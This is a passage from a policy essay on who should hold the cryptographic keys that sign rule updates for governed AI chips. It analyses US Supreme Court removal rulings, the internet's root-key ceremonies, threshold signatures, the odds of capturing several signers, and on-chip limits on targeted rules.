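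Cook's victory was partly procedural, and a footnote left Trump free to try to fire her again. In August 2026 the White House told Cook that he was considering it, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. The Associated Press also reported on the effort in *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

While their cases were pending, Cook kept her job, but the Supreme Court blocked the order that would have returned Slaughter to hers. For a signer, this interim treatment could matter more than the final judgment, because a replacement could sign a targeted update on the first day in the job.

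### Whether signing chip rules is executive power

A body that wrote rulesets would almost certainly exercise executive power as *Slaughter* describes it. A cap on training binds private companies just as an FTC rule does, and refusing a company an operating licence resembles the in-house decisions Roberts listed. A chip commission would also have a power the FTC lacks, because its rules would take effect without anyone going to court.

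Congress could try narrowing the signers' job. The Commerce Department might write each update, and an independent board might sign it after checking only that it met the statute, for example that a threshold fell within the permitted range. Even this check might count as executive power, though supporters could call it clerical. Roberts quotes *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Court said that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is the essence of executing it. A board that could refuse to sign could also stop a president from enforcing a rule, which is the kind of independence the majority rejected. If it had no discretion to refuse, it would raise fewer constitutional problems but would be a weak check.

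An independent auditor would be less open to legal challenge. It could inspect the devices that hold the keys, compare the published ruleset with what data centres were running, and report to Congress. The majority cites an earlier ruling that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head has a 15-year term, already audits federal agencies this way. An auditor could not have stopped version 41 from slowing Northfield, but it might have exposed a secret extension of the old rules for Alder.

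Congress could also create a chip commission whose members are protected from removal and hope that the Court would make another exception. This would be risky because, as Roberts notes, the Court in earlier cases struck down the invalid protection and left the rest of the agency intact. If it did so here, the commission would keep its signing keys, and the president could replace everyone who controlled them. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying in the law that the signing power ends if a court strikes down the signers' protection.

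It is less clear whether the president can remove agency staff. The person who operates the secure device that stores a key would probably be a civil servant or a lower-ranking officer. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) lists the removal of both groups among the questions the Court left undecided. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks the decision makes it possible to argue that the president may remove them too. The administration has already placed tens of thousands more jobs in a category without the usual civil service protections, through a 2026 rule that Justice Neil Gorsuch points to in his concurring opinion.

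### The Federal Reserve as a keyholder

The Federal Reserve looks like an attractive place to hold the cryptographic keys. It sets its own budget, and if governors serve full terms, a president fills only two of the seven seats in four years. The 12 regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own, run payment systems that move trillions of dollars, so they know how to protect such keys.

However, *Cook* makes the Federal Reserve a doubtful choice for governing AI chips. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding which AI models may run on a chip has little to do with interest rates or the money supply. Congress could argue that AI computing now affects employment and growth, but that argument would apply to almost any industry. Jones Day notes that nobody yet knows how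 much executive power the Federal Reserve may hold while its governors keep their protection from removal.

A court might strike down the central bank's new power, and the chips would then need another signer. Or it might decide that governors who regulate AI must be removable at will, which would also endanger the bank's control of the currency. Even without a lawsuit, companies and politicians who cared about AI rules would start fighting over appointments to the bank.

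The Reserve Banks could take a more limited role as custodians, storing the key and signing whatever another agency had approved. They already handle payments as agents of the Treasury. Keeping the key at the Reserve Banks would make it harder to steal, but would not stop an administration from ordering an abusive update through the official approval process.

### Where authority over chips sits now

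The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. The president appoints and can dismiss its head. In *Slaughter*, Roberts used Commerce as an example of a department that Congress could "commandeer" if the Court accepted Slaughter's theory.

The bureau's authority over exports does not cover how American companies use chips at home, so domestic rules would need a new law. Congress might still choose the bureau to run them, because its staff already know the chips and their manufacturers. The president would then directly control the keys from the start.

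The export-control law of 2018 also exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. If Congress copied the exemption into a domestic chip law, Northfield could not challenge version 41 under the Administrative Procedure Act and would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims, such as the retaliation claim that divided the courts in Anthropic's cases.

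### Courts, states and private bodies

Federal judges have life tenure, so a president cannot remove them. Congress could require a court's signature as well as the agency's before a chip accepts an update or officials let one company's licence lapse. Northfield could then present its case before the slowdown instead of months afterwards.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court offers a partial precedent. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges, and each year it reviews the government's procedures for collecting foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the surveillance law. It usually hears only from the government, so a chip court would also need to hear from chip owners. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize some surveillance up to seven days before a judge approves it. A chip law could similarly allow an emergency update that expired after a week unless the court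 signed it.

However, judges cannot simply run a regulatory programme. In 1792 several refused to examine veterans' pension claims because the secretary of war could revise their decisions. A court would be better at deciding whether a particular licence refusal was lawful than at choosing a training threshold. A specialist court modelled on the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms, might know more about chips, but Roberts left undecided whether such judges are protected from removal. Sotomayor saw no clear reason why they would be exempt under the majority's theory.

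The president also cannot dismiss state officials. In 43 states voters elect the attorney general, so even the governor could not dismiss that official. But in *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. The Court also worried that this would let Congress bypass the president. States could volunteer to sign, but a president might cite that concern to challenge a federal law that gave them a veto. A state could instead write rules for data centres within its borders, although Congress could override them. Northern Virginia has so many data centres that a captured Virginia government could itself do serious harm.

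The government can delegate only limited power to private and non-profit signers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding terms for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a private company help run a subsidy for phone and internet service because a federal agency kept the final say. A non-profit could therefore advise on chip rules or prepare them for an agency to approve, but the president could now dismiss the agency's leaders.

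A private veto has better support in the case law. *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) upheld a law under which federal tobacco inspections could begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Congress might similarly require chip owners' approval before a new rule took effect. But if Congress weighted votes by the number of chips owned, the largest owners would have the most votes, and they might block a safety rule they disliked or approve one that hurt a smaller rival.

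Manufacturers could also give a non-profit its key by contract, without any law. This would avoid the constitutional problem, since the non-profit would hold no government power. The contract would have to bar the manufacturer from taking the key back under political pressure. Congress could still later require chips that accepted only the government's signature.

### Narrow laws and expiry dates

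If the keys have to stay with officials the president can dismiss, Congress can at least limit what those officials may lawfully sign. The law could permit only a few kinds of rule, require each rule to apply to every owner, and ban updates that had not been public for 30 days. Gorsuch recommends enforcing such limits through existing legal doctrines, one of which requires an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power. Under a narrow statute, Northfield could argue in court that version 41 fell outside the permitted rules, which would be easier to prove than a hidden motive.

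Congress would need to set those limits before it handed over control. Gorsuch describes a "ratchet effect", in which Congress can give away a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back over a president's veto. If every member voted, that would mean 290 representatives instead of 218, and 67 senators instead of 51.

If the signing power expired automatically every two years, the president would need Congress to pass a new law to keep it, and either chamber could end it by doing nothing. Congress set expiry dates for Section 702 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, sometimes after long arguments about abuse.

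Export controls show how a president can get around an expiry date. The main law behind them lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it each year. A chip could enforce an expiry date more strictly than the statute did if it stopped accepting the agency's signature on a fixed date that no update could change. The chip would have to keep working without new rules after that date, because otherwise the expiry would disable the chips of the owners it was meant to protect.

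### Legal independence in practice

The June rulings apply only to the United States, so other countries can still protect signers by law. Research on whether such protection works is mixed. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) found that regulators with more legal independence had more independence in practice. The rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law also mattered. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), which studied regulators in western Europe, concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

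Politicians who cannot legally give a regulator orders can still influence it by appointing loyal people, and they have more reason to do so. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments in 16 western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed at agencies with greater legal independence.

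Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that greater legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the bank's governor changed was a better guide to inflation. A country choosing an institution to hold policy keys could check how often the heads of its existing regulators leave early.

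Custom can also protect officials when the law does not, but only as long as presidents respect it. Gorsuch notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, generally operated as an independent agency even though no statute expressly protected its members from dismissal.

Hungary's media regulator shows how a government can capture an agency without breaking the rules on independence. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and passed a media law that gave the five members of the Media Council nine-year terms and required a two-thirds vote to elect them. In a divided parliament, that requirement would have forced the parties to compromise, but Fidesz could meet it alone and filled all five seats with its own nominees. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had already chosen a former Fidesz member of parliament to run the wider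 media authority, and she also became the council's chair.

In 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government, citing breaches of rules on reporting programme quotas. Hungarian courts upheld the decision, and the station lost its frequency in February 2021 and moved online. The European Commission considered the refusal disproportionate and discriminatory, and took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice in 2022. A captured chip regulator could similarly refuse Northfield a licence for breaking a minor reporting rule that it doesn't enforce against other companies.

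The long terms also protected Fidesz's influence over the council in case it lost an election. The council's second chair resigned in October 2021, about a year early and six months before the next election, which let the existing majority choose a successor for another nine years. An outgoing government could keep loyal signers in office in the same way.

### The case against insulated signers

Roberts would see this as a reason to keep signers under an elected leader. When one president is responsible, voters know whom to blame and vote out. A board makes this harder because each member can blame the others. Roberts quotes James Wilson, one of the Constitution's drafters, who said that plural leadership "oftener serves to cover, than prevent malpractices". He also argues that agencies independent of the president often become more dependent on Congress.

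An insulated agency can also serve an industry. Gorsuch uses William Humphrey as an example. Humphrey seems to have owed his FTC seat mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to his close ties to timber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. The danger would be greater with AI chips, because few people outside Nvidia and the leading developers understand the hardware well enough to write rules for it. Signers might come from those companies and hope to return. A security service could also place its own people among the signers, and a rule against dismissal would then prevent an honest president from removing them.

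These are good reasons to make any insulated body easy to inspect and to keep its powers narrow. But elections are a weak check on this kind of abuse. A president faces voters on many issues at once, and few voters would notice a training threshold that slowed one company. Version 41 could do its damage in four months, while the next presidential election might be three years away. A captor who used the chips to stay in power might also make that election unfair.

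Gorsuch agreed that the president must be able to fire commissioners, but he worried about the effect on businesses "out of favor" with the White House. He wrote that a company might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution based on the rules of a third. Policy keys would give the president another way to pressure such a company.

The accountability objection is strongest against an unelected body that can impose new rules, and weaker against one that can only refuse them. Elected officials could write each update and answer for it, and the independent body would have a short period to reject it and publish its reasons. The legislature could overrule a bad refusal. A country with a parliament could set this up by ordinary law. In the United States, *Slaughter* leaves a court as the most plausible federal body to hold such a veto.

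## Dividing the keys among several signers

A court with a veto over chip rules would still be only one institution to capture. If every policy update needed signatures from several bodies that answered to different people, anyone trying to capture the system would have to win over most of them. The internet's naming system has protected its most important key in a similar way since 2010, and the organization in charge publishes nearly all of its procedures.

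### The root key of the internet

When someone types example.org into a browser, a computer called a resolver looks up the site's numerical address. The search starts at the root zone, a file that lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org or .de. Digital signatures let the resolver detect forged entries. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, holds the private root key through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers, and resolvers around the world store the matching public key. The root key signs only other keys (CircleID, 2023). Verisign, an American company, holds those keys and uses them to sign the root zone. ICANN's signatures last at most 21 days, so Verisign could not go on signing for long without ICANN.

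ICANN normally uses the root key four times a year, at a "key ceremony" in Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California. The key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that staff keep in a safe and never connect to a network. Each site has seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, and each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card. It takes three of the seven cards to activate the module. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the cards' PIN, which is 11223344 for all of them. The security therefore depends on who can reach the cards.

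According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, one staff member runs the ceremony from a written script, another records any departure from the script, and two more each open a safe. An outside auditor and a Verisign representative also attend, and members of the public can apply to watch. ICANN invites at least four officers in case one cannot take part. It streams the ceremony, which usually lasts three or four hours, and posts the script and recordings online. IANA (2026) reported that, for the sixteenth time in a row, an audit had found no exceptions in the handling of the root key.

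PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) estimates that if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of a colluding group large enough to misuse the key is less than one in a million. The officers provide only part of that protection, since at a 5% rate the chance that three or more of the seven officers at a site are dishonest is about 0.4%. The rest comes from the staff, who would have to be dishonest too. But the calculation assumes that each person chooses independently, and a single instruction from ICANN's management could reach every staff member.

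ICANN also chooses all the officers, though the current 14 come from 13 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, and says officers can be made to retire after five years. ICANN replaces no more than one long-serving officer per ceremony, which slows any attempt to change the group.

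The officers also cannot stop ICANN from signing. If too few are available and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) directs staff to film themselves, drill open the safe deposit boxes and go ahead with the signing. Staff came close to doing this in April 2020, when the pandemic kept the officers at home. ICANN had the officers' keys transferred to different staff members in the Los Angeles area, limited the ceremony to seven people on site while the officers watched by video, and produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

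This is a reasonable choice for the root zone. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without new signatures, lookups would fail around the world from July 2020. The officers serve mainly as witnesses, which they can do by video. But signers of chip rules would need the power to refuse, and a similar emergency procedure would let officials bypass a signer who disagreed by declaring them unavailable. An emergency procedure for chips should therefore allow existing rules to be renewed but no new ones to be added.

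### The 2026 key replacement

On 11 October 2026, ICANN replaced the root key for the second time. Staff had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new key after seeing it, signed with the old key, for 30 days. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key before the change. ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned, though some systems had reportedly been affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). The old key remains trusted until 11 January 2027, when ICANN plans to revoke it, and is due to be removed from the root zone on 22 March, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

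A similar waiting period would help with chips. If a new signer's key had to be public for several months before chips accepted it, a government that lost an election could not hand the keys to its allies in its last week. The drawback is that signers sometimes have to replace a stolen key quickly. The waiting period could apply only to adding keys, so that signers could cancel a stolen one immediately.

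Resolver operators also control their own software, so if ICANN abused the root key, they could switch off signature checking or install a different public key. This gives ICANN a strong reason to keep their trust. The secure enclosure would prevent chip owners from doing either.

### How the US government gave up its approval role

Until 2016, Verisign needed permission from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to change the root zone. NTIA called its role "largely clerical" because it only verified that ICANN had followed its own procedures. There is no record of NTIA ever refusing a change, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

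Some American legislators opposed giving up this role because they feared that authoritarian governments would gain control. Four states sued, but a federal court in Texas declined to intervene. The government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, and on 20 October NTIA stopped requiring Verisign to ask permission.

The government had in effect given up its signature, but ICANN, Verisign and both key sites are still in the United States. A keyholder writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) points out that the American government could stop keyholders from reaching the sites, and asks whether ICANN should build others near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. An administration that lost its key would likewise still have power over the other signers' buildings, budgets and staff.

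### The nuclear two-person rule

The United States applies a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or the means of launching it, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the bunkers that control Minuteman missiles, two officers check an incoming order against sealed codes and then turn their keys together. A second crew in another bunker normally has to do the same, so one rogue officer, or even one rogue crew, cannot launch a missile.

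The codes prove that the order is authentic, but not that it is wise or lawful. The president needs nobody's agreement to give it, not even the defence secretary's. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but a launch crew sees a short coded message without the reasons behind it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and later discharged him. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had no veto under the formal procedure, so he reportedly told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him first.

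This arrangement has a military rationale, since a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack and a slow committee could weaken deterrence. A limit on AI training is rarely so urgent. If five keyholders only confirm that an update came from the president's office, they protect against a thief or a disobedient engineer but help the president carry out an abuse. Signers can prevent that only if they have the time and the legal right to read an update and refuse it.

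### Secret sharing and threshold signatures

A group can also divide a single key mathematically. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). The people with (1, 10) and (2, 13) can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, follow it back to *x* = 0 and find 7. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height.

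To require *k* people, the dealer uses a curve instead,

**y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹**

where *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes *k* points to determine this curve. Real systems replace each number with its remainder after division by a very large prime, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.

ICANN uses secret sharing to protect the backup copies of the root key. It splits the key that encrypts them into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it, and gives the shares to seven more volunteers. If more than one share is lost, ICANN starts planning to split the key again, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Secret sharing works well for backups because people rarely need them. It is less suitable for everyday signing because the holders have to rebuild the whole key inside a machine, and whoever controls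 that machine could copy it.

Threshold signatures avoid this problem. In a Schnorr signature, a common kind, the signer calculates *r* + *cs*, where *s* is the private key, *r* is a new random number and *c* is a number that depends on the file. In the example, the secret is twice the first person's share minus the second person's, since 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. If *c* is 5, the first person picks the random number 4 and sends 4 + 5 × 20 = 104. The second picks 6 and sends 6 − 5 × 13 = −59. The total is 45, the same result someone with the whole key would get using the random number 10, because 10 + 5 × 7 = 45. Nobody had to reveal a share or rebuild the key. A full protocol adds steps to stop a dishonest participant from interfering, and the group can create its shares without a dealer who knows the secret.

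A threshold signature looks like any other signature, so the public cannot tell which signers took part. FlexHEG's update check counts separate signatures instead. If the judge and the opposition's nominee refused to sign an update, everyone could see that their signatures were missing. This exposes signers to retaliation, but it also lets voters and journalists hold them responsible.

Separate signatures also make it harder to replace the signers secretly. With a threshold signature, enough of the current holders could issue new shares to a different group while keeping the same public key, and the chips could not detect the change. With separate keys, a new signer must either get the old signer's key or have a new one added to the chips' list. Separate signatures take up slightly more space and take slightly longer to check, but this hardly matters for a file that changes every few months.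 They are the better choice for policy updates, though each signer could still use secret sharing to back up its own key.

### The odds of capturing enough signers

Suppose there are seven signers and an update needs five signatures. Suppose also that a captor has a 20% chance of winning over each signer, and that success with one does not affect the others. The 20% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate. The captor can force a rule through by capturing five, six or seven signers. There are 21 ways to choose five signers from seven, seven ways to choose six, and one way to choose all of them, so the probability is

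**21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.5%**

Blocking a rule takes fewer captured signers. If two signers refuse, the other five can still approve it, so the captor needs three, or *n* − *k* + 1 in general. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. The chance of capturing at least three of the seven is about 15%, roughly 30 times the chance of capturing five.

If an update needed six signatures, the chance of forcing one through would fall to 0.04%, but the chance of blocking one would rise to 42%. If it needed four, both chances would be 3.3%.

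These figures hold only if the signers are independent. The next table uses the same five-of-seven rule, but the captor is an official who already controls some of the signers, perhaps through the power to dismiss them. Each of the others still has a 20% chance of capture.

| Signers the official controls | Chance of forcing a rule through | Chance of blocking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 15% |
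| 1 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 2 | 6% | 67% |
| 3 | 18% | 100% |
| 4 | 49% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

An official who controls four signers needs only one of the other three, so the chance rises to 49%. An auditor who counted the keys would find nothing wrong, because there are still seven keys in seven safes.

Adding keys helps much less than adding people who can appoint the keyholders. With 15 independent signers and a threshold of 11, the chance of forcing a rule through would be about 1 in 80,000. But if three politicians each appointed five signers who obeyed them, the captor would need to win over only the three politicians. With a 20% chance of winning over each, the chance of winning over all three would be 1 in 125, which is higher than the chance of forcing a rule through with seven independent signers.

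Even signers with different appointers may not be fully independent. A terrorist attack or a frightening AI accident could make all of them more willing to approve whatever the government proposed. The 0.5% is therefore best read as a lower limit at that 20% capture rate.

### Different thresholds for different changes

A captor who can only block new rules could still force one through if the existing rules expire, because blocking would no longer leave the old rules in place. With three of the seven signers, the captor could refuse to renew the rules and threaten to stop or restrict every governed chip in the country. The other four might then agree to a targeted rule against one company to keep hospitals and banks running.

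The flexHEG designers would require fewer signatures for small changes and perhaps only one for extensions. A domestic scheme could set separate thresholds for tightening, loosening and renewing rules, and for changing the signers. The table again assumes seven independent signers, each with a 20% chance of being captured.

| Change | Signatures needed | Chance of forcing it | Chance of blocking it |
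|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or tightening a rule | 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Loosening a rule for everyone | 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Renewing the current rules unchanged | 3 of 7 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Changing the signers | 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 42% |

A captor would now need five signers to let the rules lapse, as many as it would need to write new ones. Blocking a change of signers would be fairly easy but would do little immediate harm. But if two signers permanently lost their keys, no signer could be replaced, so each would need a secure backup.

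Because the threshold for renewal is low, three captured signers could secretly extend old rules for a favoured company. Outside auditors could look for this, and chips could limit the damage by accepting extensions of only a few weeks at a time.

A chip would also have to detect which kind of change it had received. This is easy when an update only raises a cap on training from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and much harder when it replaces one safety test with another. The safest approach is to require five signatures for any change the chip cannot classify. An exemption for one company should also need five, because it loosens the rules for that company but puts its competitors at a disadvantage.

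### A possible set of domestic signers

A country that wanted seven independent signers might choose these:

| Signer | Who chooses it |
|---|---|
| AI safety agency | The government |
| National audit office | A majority of the legislature |
| Opposition nominee | The largest party outside the government |
| Judge | Senior judges, by drawing lots among themselves |
| Regional nominee | The regional governments together |
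| Scientist | Members of the national academy of sciences |
| Chip owners' nominee | Data-centre companies, with one vote each |

The safety agency would write the updates. Each signer would have its own technical staff and a fixed period in which to sign or publish its reasons for refusing. A government with a majority in the legislature would probably control the agency and the audit office. By the earlier calculation, that government would have about a 6% chance of forcing through a new restriction.

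This set of signers would suit a parliamentary country better than the United States. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not appoint members of a commission that enforced election law, so a US signer chosen by legislators could be challenged in court. Most of the other seats would probably face challenges too, under the June 2026 rulings on dismissal.

The government could replace the head of the safety agency in a day, but it already controlled that signature. To reach five signatures, it would need three more from signers it could not dismiss. A party that also won most of the regions would control a third signer. If it then packed the senior courts, it would control a fourth, and its chance of success would rise to 49%. Hungary's governing party took over the media council in a similar way.

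A government might also leave seats empty. The chips should therefore always require five signatures, even when only five signers are in office. If three seats were vacant, the other four signers could still renew the existing rules.

The legislature could abolish the arrangement, but chips already in use would keep accepting the old signers' keys unless six of those signers approved a change. The simplest way around them would be to order manufacturers to put different keys in new chips. At the growth rate assumed earlier, those chips would make up half of the country's computing after nine months. The signers could therefore delay a determined government for about a year, which might be long enough for an election or a court case.

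**Court orders.** Seven signers in one country are all subject to the same supreme court. A judge who could order one signer to sign could probably order five, so the courts might be a hidden point of control over the whole set. The law could let judges order signers to renew existing rules or lift an unlawful one, but never to approve a new restriction. Northfield could then still get help from a court, and a captured court would be less useful to the government.

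Secret orders would be more dangerous, as Apple's dispute with Britain suggests. If the police could seize five signing devices overnight under a sealed warrant, the signers' independence would not matter. Keeping the devices in different regions and requiring each signer's own credentials would make the keys harder to capture. The chips could also refuse to load a new restriction until 30 days after its publication, so that signers could warn of a seizure before it took effect. Storing some keys abroad would protect them better from the police, but would give a foreign government influence over the country's computing.

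The signers might collude by trading favours. The regional nominee could support a rule that hurt a company elsewhere in exchange for a looser rule on local data centres. A large AI developer might also gain influence over three signers, enough to block every new safety rule, without bribing anyone. It could do this by paying for research at the academy, employing people in several regions and leading the chip owners' group. Because of this weakness, a country that feared reckless developers more than its own government might drop the owners' seat or lower the threshold to four.

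Honest signers can also fail together, especially if they all rely on the safety agency's summary of an update. Seven busy signers might well have approved version 41, the rule that slowed Northfield. They would have been more likely to spot the problem if Northfield could have told them about the four-month wait for a test before they signed. Three of them could then have refused to sign until a second laboratory opened.

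## Limits built into the chip on what updates may do

Seven signers might approve a rule like version 41 by mistake, and would approve it on purpose if they were captured. A chip could protect its owner in both cases if it rejected certain rules even when every signature was valid. The update check that Petrie and Aarne published only counts signatures, so engineers would have to add a second check on the rules themselves, in code that no update can change. Otherwise a captor could sign one update to remove the check and another to impose the abusive rule.

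### One ruleset for every chip

The simplest limit would require one ruleset for all chips and forbid rules that refer to a particular device or owner. Searching finished rules for hidden exceptions would be unreliable. Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can predict every program's behavior from its code. It would be safer to write rulesets in a restricted language with no command for reading a chip's serial number. The chip would reject any file containing commands from outside that language, so a signer could not write a rule that slowed only a list of 40,000 chips belonging to Northfield.

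Governed chips still need identifiers for other purposes. When Petrie and Aarne's chips form a cluster, each guarantee processor uses device IDs to find its neighbours' public keys. In one version, it must request permission to connect from an outside governance system, and whoever ran that system could refuse one company's chips without changing the ruleset. In the other, it finds the keys in a local table, which protects better against capture because nobody has to approve the cluster. Counting operations does not require permanent identifiers, because each chip can use a temporary session number.

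Even with a ban on identifiers, a signer could pick out a company by its technical habits, such as its training methods or cluster sizes. Three yes-or-no properties have eight possible combinations, which could be enough to tell five leading developers apart. The ban also wouldn't stop a government from secretly sending Alder an extension of the old rules.

### A cap that stops one developer

Suppose developer A uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations per training run and developer B uses 8 × 10²⁶. The signers approve a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ per run. Every chip in the country loads the same file, which mentions neither company. A's training runs finish normally. B's chips count their operations until they reach the cap, five-eighths of the way through the run, and the guarantee processors block the next step.

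B might be able to finish in stages. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring data entering a large run to be several months old, so that developers can't immediately restart from a saved model. With a three-month delay, B could train up to the cap, save the unfinished model, wait, and then do the remaining 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This would delay B by at least three months and A not at all.

The signers could also time a change in the cap to favour one company. If A's training runs grew fivefold a year, the industry's recent rate, A would reach the cap after about four months. Signers who favoured A could then raise the cap to 10²⁷. Each version would apply equally to both companies, so only the sequence of versions would suggest favouritism.

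A chip could not distinguish a training cap meant to hold back one company from a cap meant for safety. Any cap on training affects the largest runs first, so if one company is well ahead, a genuine safety rule may stop only that company. A chip that rejected every rule affecting only one company would block sensible rules too. It would also need a reliable list of who was training what.

In discussing international rules, Aarne and Petrie considered a permanent ban on rulesets that advantage or disadvantage particular states, and concluded that such a ban is difficult to express in precise technical terms. A similar ban for companies would be no easier to express.

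American export policy shows how general criteria can cover just a couple of products. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The January 2026 rule that put this into effect used performance thresholds. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the criteria for the fee suggested that only those two chips would qualify. Trump had already named the products publicly, and the rule granted permission instead of imposing a penalty. But someone reading only the thresholds would have had to compare them with the chips on the market to find out whom they helped.

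### Facts that a chip cannot detect

Courts have more experience with rules that look neutral. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required aptitude tests for promotion, the US Supreme Court held that civil rights law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", which lawyers call disparate impact. According to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), a neutral employment practice can be illegal if it disproportionately affects a protected group and is not demonstrably related to job performance. Workers can also win by identifying a less harmful practice that would serve the employer equally well.

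Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, have to serve the public on fair terms. The Communications Act of 1934 forbids them "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between customers who buy a similar service. A carrier may still charge two customers different prices if it has a good reason, such as one costing more to serve.

A judge applying tests like these to the 5 × 10²⁶ cap would need to know which developers were planning larger runs and whether those runs were more dangerous than A's. The judge would also ask whether a safety test could have reduced the danger without stopping B. This information is in company plans, accident reports and the signers' discussions, and none of it passes through a guarantee processor.

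Evidence of motive also lies outside the chip. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court said judges looking for a hidden discriminatory purpose could consider the events leading up to a decision and any departure from normal procedure. If the signers raised the cap a week after A outgrew it, B could use the timing as evidence.

Disparate-impact law protects groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex, so AI developers would need a statute of their own. That statute would have to include the protection explicitly, because an administration can repeal protections that exist only in regulations. The Justice Department did this in December 2025 for organizations that receive federal money (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 and the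 Education Department in July (Insurance Journal and Education Week, 2026). The protection for workers survives because Congress wrote it into the statute. The Justice Department now considers even that protection unconstitutional, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026), but the department's opinion does not repeal it.

Trump and other critics of disparate impact argue that the threat of lawsuits stops businesses from making decisions on merit. A comparable law for chip rules would create a similar problem, since any developer stopped by a safety rule could claim that the rule targeted it. The law could discourage weak claims by requiring the developer to show both that the rule burdened it unusually and that the safety justification was poor. Some lawsuits would still delay rules that the country needed.

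### Publication before a rule takes effect

To enforce a 30-day wait before new rules take effect, a chip would need proof that the signers had published the update at least 30 days earlier. B could use the wait to object or go to court. For comparison, Anthropic got its temporary injunction 17 days after it sued.

Web browsers already require proof of publication for website certificates. These are signed files, issued by companies called certificate authorities, that help a browser confirm it has reached the real site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that this attack prompted the creation of certificate transparency, a system of public logs.

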